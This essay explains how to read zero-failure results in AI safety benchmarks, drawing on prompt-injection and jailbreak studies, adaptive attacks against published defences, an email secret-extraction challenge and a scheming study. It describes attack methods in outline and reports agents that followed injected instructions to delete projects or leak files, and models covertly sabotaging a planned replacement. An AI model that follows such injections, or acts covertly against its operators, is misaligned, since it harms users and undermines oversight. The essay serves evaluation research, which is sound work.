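If the repeats are independent once the scenario is fixed, 720 clean runs still show that the model's average failure rate on those 72 scenarios is probably below 0.42%. Nearly everyone who reads a benchmark wants to generalise to other scenarios of the same kind, and that requires the correction.

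Large headline counts often rest on a much smaller number of distinct cases. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,500 long interactions with AI agents, built from 35 scenarios and 22 types of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts attempts rather than distinct harmful requests, so a request disguised in several ways counts several times. Neither practice is wrong, but the headline count shouldn't be used as n in the rule of three.

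### One attempt or many

An attacker who can keep trying cares less about the success rate per attempt than about the chance that at least one attempt works. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A low limit on the failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try many times. After 720 independent trials with no failures, the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence is 0.42%. At that rate, an attacker would succeed at least once 34% of the time with 100 attempts and 95% of the time with 720. The 95% figure follows from the definition of the limit, so a clean run of any length leaves open a rate at which an attacker with the same number of attempts would very likely succeed.

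The formula can be badly wrong when attempts aren't independent. Anthropic allowed Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, 200 attempts at each scenario in its coding and computer-use tests. The system card gives the per-attempt success rate and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The last column below applies the formula to the per-attempt rate. All figures are for Opus 5 with reasoning on and safeguards off.

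| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios ever broken | Scenarios the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

Attackers succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in the coding and computer-use tests, but they broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. All of the roughly 15 computer-use successes were in that one scenario. The per-attempt rate would have been about the same if those successes had been spread across all 14 scenarios.

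The formula predicts too many broken scenarios because it assumes that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. When some are easy to break and others nearly impossible, successes are concentrated in the easy ones, and only the first success in each scenario adds to the count. The same happens with a fixed attack set. In a Gray Swan benchmark that Anthropic cites, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%.

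The two measures can move in opposite directions. Anthropic repeated the coding test with a safeguard that checks incoming material for injections. For Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Changes this small may be chance, but a reader who saw only one measure would have missed the opposite change in the other.

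The rule of three understates the risk when an attacker learns from failed attempts, because early attempts are then weak evidence about later ones. Suppose someone fails 50 times, works out from the refusals which phrasings the model refuses, and then finds one that works almost every time. After the 50 failures, the rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at 6%, but the next attempt is far more likely to succeed than that because it uses a different attack.

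Evaluators can avoid the formula by counting directly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a study of a public attack competition, plots the cumulative number of successful attacks against the number of attempts on each model. Its success rate counts every chat, including those that participants never submitted as successful attacks, so it isn't directly comparable with a rate per submission. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes the attack success rate from a break rate, the share of scenarios in which any attempt works. It notes that Shade is designed to explore many dead ends, which lowers the attack success rate. Attempts at cyber misuse, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection seldom worked against Beam, but a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios.

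If no attempt succeeds, no scenario is broken, so both measures are zero. How much that zero shows depends on the number of attempts at each scenario. Zero broken scenarios out of 40 is evidence about attackers who make up to 200 attempts of that kind if the test made 200 attempts at each scenario, but only about attackers who try once if it made one.

### The attacks behind the number

All these limits assume that the trials are a random sample from some population of attacks, and they apply only to that population. A real attacker looks for an attack that works instead of drawing one at random. A test can easily miss an attack that succeeds every time if it makes up one in ten thousand of the attacks that the evaluators might have drawn.

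The red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 shows that even a large sample of one kind of attack can reveal little about a model's vulnerability to others. One family of attacks, h4rm3l, disguises harmful requests with fixed transformations. It succeeded against Fable 5 only 17 times in roughly 50,000 attempts, or 0.04%. Two other families, TAP and PAP, had a combined success rate of 2.72% against the same model, nearly 70 times as high. An evaluator who used only h4rm3l would have estimated its success rate very precisely but missed the model's greater vulnerability to TAP and PAP.

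Reflection AI recorded no successful injections against Beam in 560 episodes of one test, with a short defensive instruction in the prompt. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 0.5%, or 5% if only the 60 underlying user tasks count as independent trials. But every episode used the same injection template, a message posing as the user. The company writes that 0.00% means no observed successes, "not a zero failure rate against other attacks or environments."

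How much a zero rules out also depends on where the attacks came from. For a later version of its benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks from its public competitions. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that models targeted in those competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because participants had often tailored their attacks to them. Anthropic therefore reports only models that were not targets. This makes the comparison fairer, but people developed these attacks against other models, so a limit calculated from the results does not cover what the same people could do with a few weeks to work on the new model.

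More trials also cannot show whether a zero is due to the model or to the test. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical research, a report of no adverse events raises the questions of how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients. In a safety benchmark, a model that resists every attack and a scorer that misses every failure both produce zeros, however many trials the evaluators run.

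The Opus 5 browsing test also produced a zero, with no successes in 1,290 attempts across the 129 scenarios. The news site The Decoder credited the model in an article headlined *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but Anthropic had obtained that zero with a set of safeguards switched on. A hundred times as many attempts in the same configuration would have lowered the upper limit on the success rate without revealing the headline's mistake. The run with the safeguards off revealed it with no more attempts than the first, because 3.70% of them succeeded.

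## Attacks too weak to test the model

Many safety benchmarks use a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written in advance and not adjusted to the system under test. Fixed sets take little effort to use, and they make models easy to compare because every model faces the same attacks. But real attackers can watch how a system responds and change their approach. Evaluators imitate them with adaptive attacks, which they revise based on the system's responses.

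### The lesson from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers learned years ago that a failed attack can be misleading. A classifier that correctly labels a photo of a cat may mislabel it as a dog after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The standard way to find such a change is to calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates, and repeats hundreds or thousands of times.

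By 2018, many published defences seemed to withstand this attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods held up even against an attacker who knew everything about the classifier. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, some by design and some by accident. Images that would fool the classifier still existed, but the standard attack could no longer find them.

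Some defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, using a step that had no usable gradient. Because the cleaned image looked much like the original, Athalye and colleagues calculated the gradient as though the step had changed nothing. This approximation pointed the attack in roughly the right direction. With this and similar changes to the attacks, they defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. Four of the seven classified no images correctly under the new attacks.

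The remaining two defences trained the classifier on adversarial images, and kept 47% and 15% accuracy under attack. The original evaluation of the better one had already checked for the usual signs of a broken attack. One sign is that the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image. It should always succeed then, because it could replace the cat with a dog. Another sign is that random guessing finds a change that fools the classifier when the gradient method missed it.

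Within two years of this criticism, nearly every new defence paper reported an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless got around all thirteen defences they studied in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Many of the defence papers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without adjusting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the evidence for the underlying techniques was weak, not that the techniques were worthless. Training on adversarial images still holds up in tests, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), although it becomes impractical for large models and protects poorly against other kinds of attack.

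### Twelve defences for language models

Much the same thing then happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using a method suited to each. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In every method, the attacker proposes some attacks, scores how close each came to working, and uses the best to write the next batch. A language model writes the attacks in two of the three automated versions. The third calculates gradients to choose which words to replace, much like the attacks on image classifiers.

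The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, from a published 2% to 96%. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Against these two defences, Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% for both with their own search. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scorer.

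Their results for two models show that a zero from a fixed attack is hard to interpret. PIGuard, in the table below, is a classifier that screens incoming text for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and attributes any action that appears in both runs to an injection.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
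|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini scored zero on the fixed attack with every defence and with none. Anyone who tested a new defence only on this model would have got a perfect result, even if the defence did nothing. The Gemini results suggest that PIGuard stops this attack and that Spotlighting barely affects it, but the two defences look identical on GPT-5 Mini.

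The zero for the undefended GPT-5 Mini was also informative. The same attack worked on Gemini 30% of the time, so GPT-5 Mini was better at resisting it. GPT-5 Mini also withstood the adaptive attack in a quarter of cases, and successful attacks needed a median of 58 queries instead of 13. But the zero doesn't show that the model was nearly immune, because the adaptive attack succeeded in the other 75% of cases. By the formula in the previous section, zero successes in 80 cases gives an upper limit of about 3.7%, but that limit applies only to the fixed attack.

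Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both humans and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. The comparison favours the humans, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

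### Revising an attack or just repeating it

Adaptive attacks usually get many more attempts than fixed ones, so some of their advantage could come from the extra attempts alone. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, first tried a ready-made injection on each of 1,024 tasks, then let the attacker revise it over up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 0.49% to 65%. Repeating the original injections 64 times at the same average rate could be expected to break at most 27% of the tasks, so revising the attacks must have helped.

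For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 2.05% to 31%. The same calculation gives a ceiling of 73%, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase. That seems unlikely, because an injection that fails on a task once will probably fail on it again, but only a run that repeated the original injections 64 times could confirm this.

The fixed injections also gave a misleading ranking of the models. Sonnet 5 looked four times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5 but was less than half as vulnerable to the adaptive attack. Kimi K2, at 0.59%, looked like one of the safest of the seven models but was the easiest to break with the adaptive attack, at 95%.

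### When the adaptive attack fails too

A zero from an adaptive attack has the same two possible explanations. *RAISED* (2026) proposes a way of training agents to resist injections and describes an attempt to test it with an attack program that learns from its successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program never succeeded, so it could not learn which attacks were promising. This resembles the image attacks that had no gradient to follow. The paper does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness. They would have been more informative if the program had broken most of the other combinations.

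One remedy is to train the attacker on easier problems first. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) did this with a small language model, which then succeeded against frontier models. A standard fixed injection had scored 0.0% in every group of tasks. An attacker that succeeds even occasionally against a new target can use those successes to keep improving.

Some defences have survived so far. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive injections, tested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. It got past four, including PIGuard, where the success rate rose from zero to 28%, but failed against Progent, which controls an agent's actions from outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) had a similar result with a different attack, which succeeded against Progent 2.6% of the time, compared with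 4.2% for the standard attack. The paper warns that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. These two failed attempts make Progent somewhat more credible, though neither involved nearly as much effort as Nasr and colleagues put into breaking twelve defences.

### Thirty attacks on the same models

Even without adaptation, the choice of attack can decide the result. *PIArena* (2026) tried three kinds of injection on one undefended model with one set of questions, and they succeeded 10%, 28% and 99% of the time. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 jailbreaks. Their success rates against GPT-5.1 averaged 29.5%, ranging from 0% for six attacks to 94% for another. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model also from OpenAI, the average was 9.1% and 15 of the 30 attacks scored 0%, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

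An evaluator who picked one of the 30 attacks at random to test GPT-OSS-120B would have an even chance of reporting a zero. With three attacks the chance would be 11%, and with five about 2%. So even a few attacks make a misleading zero less likely, provided that the evaluator doesn't pick several of the same kind. Attacks that wrapped the request in code or another formal structure succeeded against GPT-OSS-120B only 2% of the time on average, so a test made up of these would have missed its weakness almost entirely. The same kind of attack succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-5.1.

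GPT-5.1 deserves real credit for resisting the six attacks that failed completely against it, though this is little evidence of how well it resists the other 24. All 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the attacks worked and the scorer could recognise a success. Age may partly explain the zeros, since at least two of the six attacks date from 2023 and OpenAI had plenty of time to train against them. But an attack from October 2024 still succeeded 78% of the time.

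Calling an attack "strong" or "weak" without naming the target can be misleading, because the same attack can work on one model and fail on another. The attack that succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1 always worked on Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, but never worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

### Where the attacks came from

Benchmark designers often collect attacks that have already succeeded against some model, so the attacks are known to work. How much they reveal about a different model depends on which model they first succeeded against. The clearest evidence comes from the public competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, where 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

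The organisers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks and tried them on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time but never on Opus 4.5. Dziemian (2026), one of the organisers, concludes in the summary *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can probably crack them all.

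A set of attacks collected mostly against weaker models will make a strong model look safer than it is. The full set of 2,679 attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5, or about 67 times. The 44 attacks that had originally broken Opus 4.5 made up under 2% of the set, but they worked again at least half the time, so they accounted for roughly a third or more of the successes. Removing them would have lowered the success rate without making the model any more robust.

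The organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL. To limit the harm from publication, they chose attacks that had failed on all the closed models, so anyone who runs these 95 on one of those models should expect a result at or near zero. To keep the full benchmark current, the organisers have repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to Reflection AI.

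These transfer results come from only 44 attacks, and participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern for jailbreaks, which transferred easily from larger models to smaller ones but much less easily to the largest. But *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle payments, found that attacks seldom transferred at three of its levels when success meant making a forbidden payment. At those levels, 83 of 2,809 attacks got at least one of 14 models to make such a payment, but 71 of the 83 worked on only one or two models and none worked on more than five. At another level, where the prompt told the models to comply, some attacks worked on 13 of the 14, which the paper attributes to the instruction. An attack that breaks a robust model is a good candidate for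 testing others, but it may fail on them for reasons unrelated to their general robustness.

### Six thousand emails

In February 2026, the programmer Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address, a file of secrets and an instruction never to reveal them, and invited the public to extract the file by email. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Irarrázaval writes in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026) that about 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails in the first three days. They posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies, and wrote in several languages. In June, the software developer Willison (2026) reported that 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts and nobody had obtained the secrets.

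Critics can fairly object that the attacks were weak. Most people made a single attempt and got almost no feedback when it failed. According to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), the agent did not reply to unsuccessful emails, and the public log showed only the sender and the time. The attackers therefore couldn't adapt, and the 6,000 emails were closer to a large fixed set of attacks than to a determined search for one that worked.

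Even with weak attacks, the zero is some evidence that Opus 4.6 can resist them. It would be no evidence only if practically any model would have kept the secret through 6,000 attempts by people competing for a prize that reached $1,000. The public competition suggests otherwise, since its weaker models failed several times in every hundred attempts, although attackers there could see the model's responses.

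The strength of this evidence is harder to judge. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the success rate for 6,000 independent attempts, but these were far from independent. After a few hundred attacks the agent began skipping emails that looked like injections, and at around the 500th it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. An agent that receives one malicious email in an ordinary inbox would have no such warning. For a rough comparison, attackers in the competition succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5. At that rate, 6,000 attempts would have produced about 30 leaks, so luck is a poor explanation for the zero. The newer model, the defensive prompt and the conditions of the challenge could each explain the difference.

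Irarrázaval thinks the model is probably the main reason nobody succeeded, and says he would like to test weaker models. He hasn't yet reported testing any, or running Opus 4.6 without the defensive prompt. If the earlier four-cell table compared prompts instead of attacks, only one cell would have a result.

The prompt was about 15 lines long. It named the secret file and told the agent that nothing in an email should lead it to reveal credentials or run commands. Prompts like this can be very effective against attacks that aren't tailored to them. *CounterSteer* (2026) replayed injections written against other models in another public challenge, and they succeeded 7.0% of the time. Removing two short defensive instructions raised the rate to 25.4%, but keeping either one held it near 7%, so the instructions were largely redundant. But Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching did almost nothing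 to protect Gemini 2.5 Pro from the adaptive attack in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Conditions in the email challenge were close to ideal for a defensive prompt because the attackers had so little chance to work around it.

Restricting the attackers to email also helped the defence, both by depriving them of feedback and by requiring them to make the agent break two rules. The agent had instructions not to reveal the secret and not to send any message without its owner's approval, though it was technically able to send one. An email that persuaded it to copy the secret into a note for its owner would not have won the prize. The agent might have been easier to manipulate through a long conversation, or through instructions planted in a web page or document that it trusted more than a stranger's email. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than one who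 sends 20 variations at once.

Willison takes the challenge as a sign that developers' efforts to train models against prompt injection are working. He still advises against deploying an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

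## Incapable models, blanket refusals and scorers that miss failures

A model can follow an attack and still score zero, because it may be unable to finish what the attacker asked for, or it may finish and the scorer may miss it. A model can also score zero by refusing every request, even if it can't tell an attack from an ordinary request.

### Diverted agents that could not finish the attack

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests web-browsing agents on working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The user asks for something trivial, such as upvoting a post, but an attacker has left a message telling the agent that it must first do something else, such as delete the user's project. The attacker can write posts but can't otherwise change the site. The 84 tests combine 21 attacker goals with two user tasks and two ways of writing the message.

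WASP has two success rates. For the intermediate rate, a language model judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection diverted it from the user's task. For the end-to-end rate, a fixed rule checks the final state of the site, for instance whether the project is gone. In the product from the first section, the intermediate rate is roughly r × g, the chance that the injection reaches the model and the model follows it. The end-to-end rate also includes c, the chance that the model completes the act.

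| Model and setup | Injection diverted the agent | Agent completed the attack | Agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, tool calling | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tool calling | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard setup | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o, standard setup | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
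| GPT-4o, standard setup with defensive prompt | 16.7% | 0.0% | 86.9% |

Injections diverted OpenAI's o1 in 72 of the 84 tests, but it completed the attack in 14. They diverted GPT-4o-mini, in the tool-calling setup, in 45 tests, but it never completed an attack.

In that setup, GPT-4o-mini's end-to-end rate fell from 2.4% to zero, probably more because the model handled tasks poorly than because it resisted injections. Injections diverted it more often than in the standard setup, and it completed the user's own simple task only 30% of the time instead of 75%. A reader who saw only the end-to-end rates would probably credit OpenAI's training, because the setup should have been safer: it passes web pages to the model as tool output, which the model was trained to treat as less authoritative than the user's instructions.

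GPT-4o's zero has a different mix of causes. The defensive prompt did help the model resist, cutting the number of diversions from 27 to 14. The fall in the end-to-end rate from 1.2% to zero adds almost nothing to that evidence. Without the prompt, only one of the 27 diversions led to a completed attack, and at that rate 14 diversions would lead to none about 59% of the time.

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand in one set of tests. In nearly half of the tests, the agent's first action after encountering the injection served the attacker. Sometimes the agent then went back to the user's task, but often it got confused and clicked on something irrelevant while its reasoning was still about the attacker's goal. The researchers call this "security through incompetence."

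Incapacity may not explain every unfinished attack. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, point out that WASP's user tasks take one or two steps, while some of the attacks take many and lead to other pages. An agent might abandon an attack it could have completed because it was too much work. Some agents may never have read the injection. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can post the comment the user wants without reading the text that contains the attack. Its version of the test makes the agent choose between two comments depending on what the text says. Skipping the text can't explain the runs in which an injection diverted the agent, but it may explain some of the others.

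### What happened when agents became more capable

If a model becomes more competent but stays equally willing to comply, its end-to-end rate rises towards its intermediate rate. For GPT-4o-mini with tool calling, that would mean a rise from 0% to as much as 54%.

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measures attempted attacks separately from successful ones. Its agents operate a Linux desktop and several web applications, and injected instructions tell them to delete files, stop services or send private files to the attacker. A program checks whether the attack succeeded, and a language model judges whether the agent attempted it. No agent leaked a file on the copies of Reddit and the file-sharing site OwnCloud, although GPT-4o attempted to in 88% of the Reddit tests and 73% of the OwnCloud ones. On the chat application RocketChat, where leaking a file only takes a message, GPT-4o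 attempted it in every test and succeeded in 30%. Since it also attempted the leak in most of the Reddit tests, the easier route probably accounts for most of the difference in success.

Liao and colleagues later ran several generations of Claude agents on the 50 tasks where attacks had succeeded most often, and examined by hand why attacks failed. Their counts are detailed enough to work out r, g and c separately.

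| Agent | Reached the injection (r) | Went along with it (g) | Completed the attack (c) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 (78%) | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 (96%) | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50% |

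The attack success rate rose from 50% with Sonnet 3.7 to 83% with Opus 4.5, although both agents followed about nine in ten of the injections they encountered. The rate rose because Opus 4.5 was better at finding the right page and completing the task.

Opus 4.6 has the same success rate as Sonnet 3.7, so the last column doesn't show the progress between them. Of the 25 failed attacks on Sonnet 3.7, 22 failed because the agent got lost or made mistakes carrying out the act, while all 25 on Opus 4.6 failed because the model recognised the injection. Sonnet 4.5, at 60%, is not in the table because ten of its runs ended abruptly and it is unclear which step to attribute them to. The tasks are ones on which earlier agents did badly, so the g column overstates how readily these models follow injections in general.

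The zeros for leaking files haven't lasted either. *SIR* (2026), which uses an attacker that improves its own methods, reports success in 20% of data-theft cases against Claude 4.6 and 10% against Claude 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. These rates are based on the data-theft cases alone, a small share of the 50 cases, and the stronger attacker may have contributed as much to them as the agents' greater capability.

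Incapacity is usually a poor explanation for a low score by the newest agents. In *ANGLER*, GPT-4o engaged with 83.3% of injected pop-ups. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of any of the four kinds of attack built into web pages, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 with at most 2.3%. Both newer models completed about a third of the attacks that used direct prompt injection. They could evidently carry out harmful tasks in this benchmark, so their rates on the other attacks were low mostly because those attacks didn't deceive them.

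Seip and colleagues revised WASP so that the attacks varied in how much work they required, then tested an undefended agent running GPT-5.6-Luna on 42 of the resulting tasks. It completed the user's task 97.6% of the time and the attack 7.1% of the time. The agent was clearly competent, but the low attack success rate doesn't show that it was robust in general, because attacks on the same agent succeeded 38.5% of the time on 65 tasks adapted from RedTeamCUA. Those attacks present the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task, whereas an agent can ignore WASP's injections and still do everything the user wants. Attack success rates on the revised WASP seem to be low partly because the attacks are easy to ignore, while the original's rates were low in 2025 largely because the agents were clumsy.

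A zero is stronger evidence that a model resists attacks when the same agent completes the user's tasks. Seip and colleagues tried ten of their hardest attacks on Claude Opus 5, which resisted all ten and completed all ten tasks. In one scenario, the user wants to send a sales report to a colleague, and an attacker has written from a lookalike address. The attack differs from the task only in the recipient, so an agent that can email the colleague can also email the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5 emailed the attacker twice. Ten trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%, and Anthropic's safety classifiers were running, so they may have contributed to the result.

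### Models that refuse everything

Evtimov and colleagues also count completed user tasks, because an agent that does nothing would otherwise look perfectly secure. CaMeL-CUA, a version of the CaMeL defence for agents that operate a screen, is a less extreme case. No attack on it succeeded in tests by Seip and colleagues, but with the model Qwen3.8-27B it completed only 18.5% of user tasks in the RedTeamCUA set, compared with 95.4% for the undefended agent. The defence makes its plan before reading anything on the screen, which does protect it against injected instructions, but many of its runs would have been harmless anyway because the agent got stuck.

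Jailbreak tests are harder to interpret, because a robust model should refuse harmful requests. Even a very high refusal rate can leave it unclear how a model behaves when it does engage. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried to separate refusal from behavior after engagement. This is the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from the earlier discussion of h4rm3l attacks, and it now includes Fable 5.1. Each model received the same 7,826 harmful requests under two other kinds of attack. In TAP, an attacking model tries many versions of a prompt and develops the most promising ones. In PAP, the attacking model rewrites the request once, using a persuasive framing such as an appeal to authority.

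The models differed greatly in how often they replied, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Franco therefore also calculated success rates for only the attempts that got a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply, both attacks | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP success, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| TAP success, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
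| PAP success, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAP success, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Under TAP, Fable 5 looks much more robust than Opus 4.8, but the two are nearly equal once empty replies are excluded. Under PAP, a large difference remains. Franco writes that excluding empty replies changes nothing under PAP, but this is a slight exaggeration, since Opus 4.8's rate falls from about seven times Fable 5's to about four and a half times. The order of the models stays the same, and empty replies can't explain most of the gap. Comparisons with Fable 5.1 are less certain because Franco used a different attacking model for it.

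The "replies only" rates correct for silence but not for written refusals, which count as replies. The models also didn't reply to the same requests. If Fable 5 stays silent mainly on the most dangerous ones, the requests it answers are milder than those Opus 4.8 answers, and the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Fable 5's silence is also more than a flaw in the measurement, because someone who asks for ransomware and gets no reply has not obtained any. The study can't show whether the silence counts as robustness, since that depends on how the model treats harmless requests and the study sent only harmful ones. The item response study described earlier found that models that refuse harmful requests most strictly tend to refuse harmless ones that look similar. An empty reply can also come from a guardrail in front of the model.

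### Open objections mistaken for indifference

Even an accurate zero can mislead if readers take it as the answer to a different question. This happened to researchers studying scheming, which means covertly pursuing one's own goal while appearing to comply, in 2026. In their main scenario, a model working as a defensive security agent learns that its operators plan to turn it into an attack tool. A detector then records whether the model takes covert action, such as sabotaging the replacement.

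The plan threatens both the model's own goal and other people, so a model might act for either reason. The researchers built four conditions to separate these reasons. In condition C, for example, the model keeps its job, but its operators are about to deploy a harmful system alongside it.

The detector recorded so little covert action by the model Minimax-M3 that the researchers almost dropped it from the study. They then built a second classifier, which read each transcript and sorted the model's response as covert, open or absent. An open response meant objecting through legitimate channels, for instance by writing a report that recommended against the deployment.

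| Condition | Threat to the model's goal | Harm to others | Minimax-M3: covert action detected | Minimax-M3: any response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 8% | 90% |
| B | Yes | No | 3% | 62% |
| C | No | Yes | 0% | 79% |
| D | No | No | 0% | 5% |

Minimax-M3 had responded to the harmful plans most of the time, almost always openly. Condition D had nothing to object to, and the classifier found hardly any responses there, so it works as a check on the classifier. The contrast was even sharper for Claude Opus 4.6 in condition C. The detector recorded covert action in 12% of its 60 runs, but the model responded in all 60, openly in 88% of them.

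The detector correctly found that Minimax-M3 and Opus seldom or never acted covertly, which is good news about scheming. But it was a mistake to read the low rates as indifference. A model that never noticed the harmful plan and a model that objected to it in writing would both score zero for covert action, though only the second would have shown concern for the people at risk.

The new classifier matched one person's labels on all 35 transcripts that the researchers had not used to develop it. This is a fairly small check, but the main contrast is large enough that a modest error rate wouldn't remove it.

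The same project also produced a false alarm. The researchers measured how much more often a model acted covertly when it believed no one was watching, and o1 showed a difference of 40 percentage points, the largest in the project, because of a scoring bug. Some scenarios began with a blank results file that the model was supposed to fill in. The scorer recorded a covert violation on the first turn, before the model had written anything, because the required items were missing. A violation on any turn marked the whole run as a violation, even if the model filled in the file later. Of the 712 runs that the bug affected, 676 were false alarms, and after the correction o1's difference was zero.

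This episode made the corrected zero more credible, because the researchers had read the transcripts and knew how the scorer classified runs. A similar bug in the other direction could have gone unnoticed for much longer. If the starting file had already contained an acceptable answer, the scorer might have passed every run, and the resulting zeros would have given nobody a reason to check.

### Judges that miss harmful answers

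A zero is weaker evidence of a low failure rate when the scorer misses some failures. If the scorer catches a share s of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n independent trials with no recorded failures is about 3/(n × s) instead of 3/n. For 100 trials, the limit is 3% if the scorer catches every failure, 6% if it catches half and 30% if it catches a tenth. Trials with no recorded failures provide no information about s.

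There is more evidence about false alarms than about misses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits the language models that researchers use as judges in jailbreak tests. People labeled 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers.

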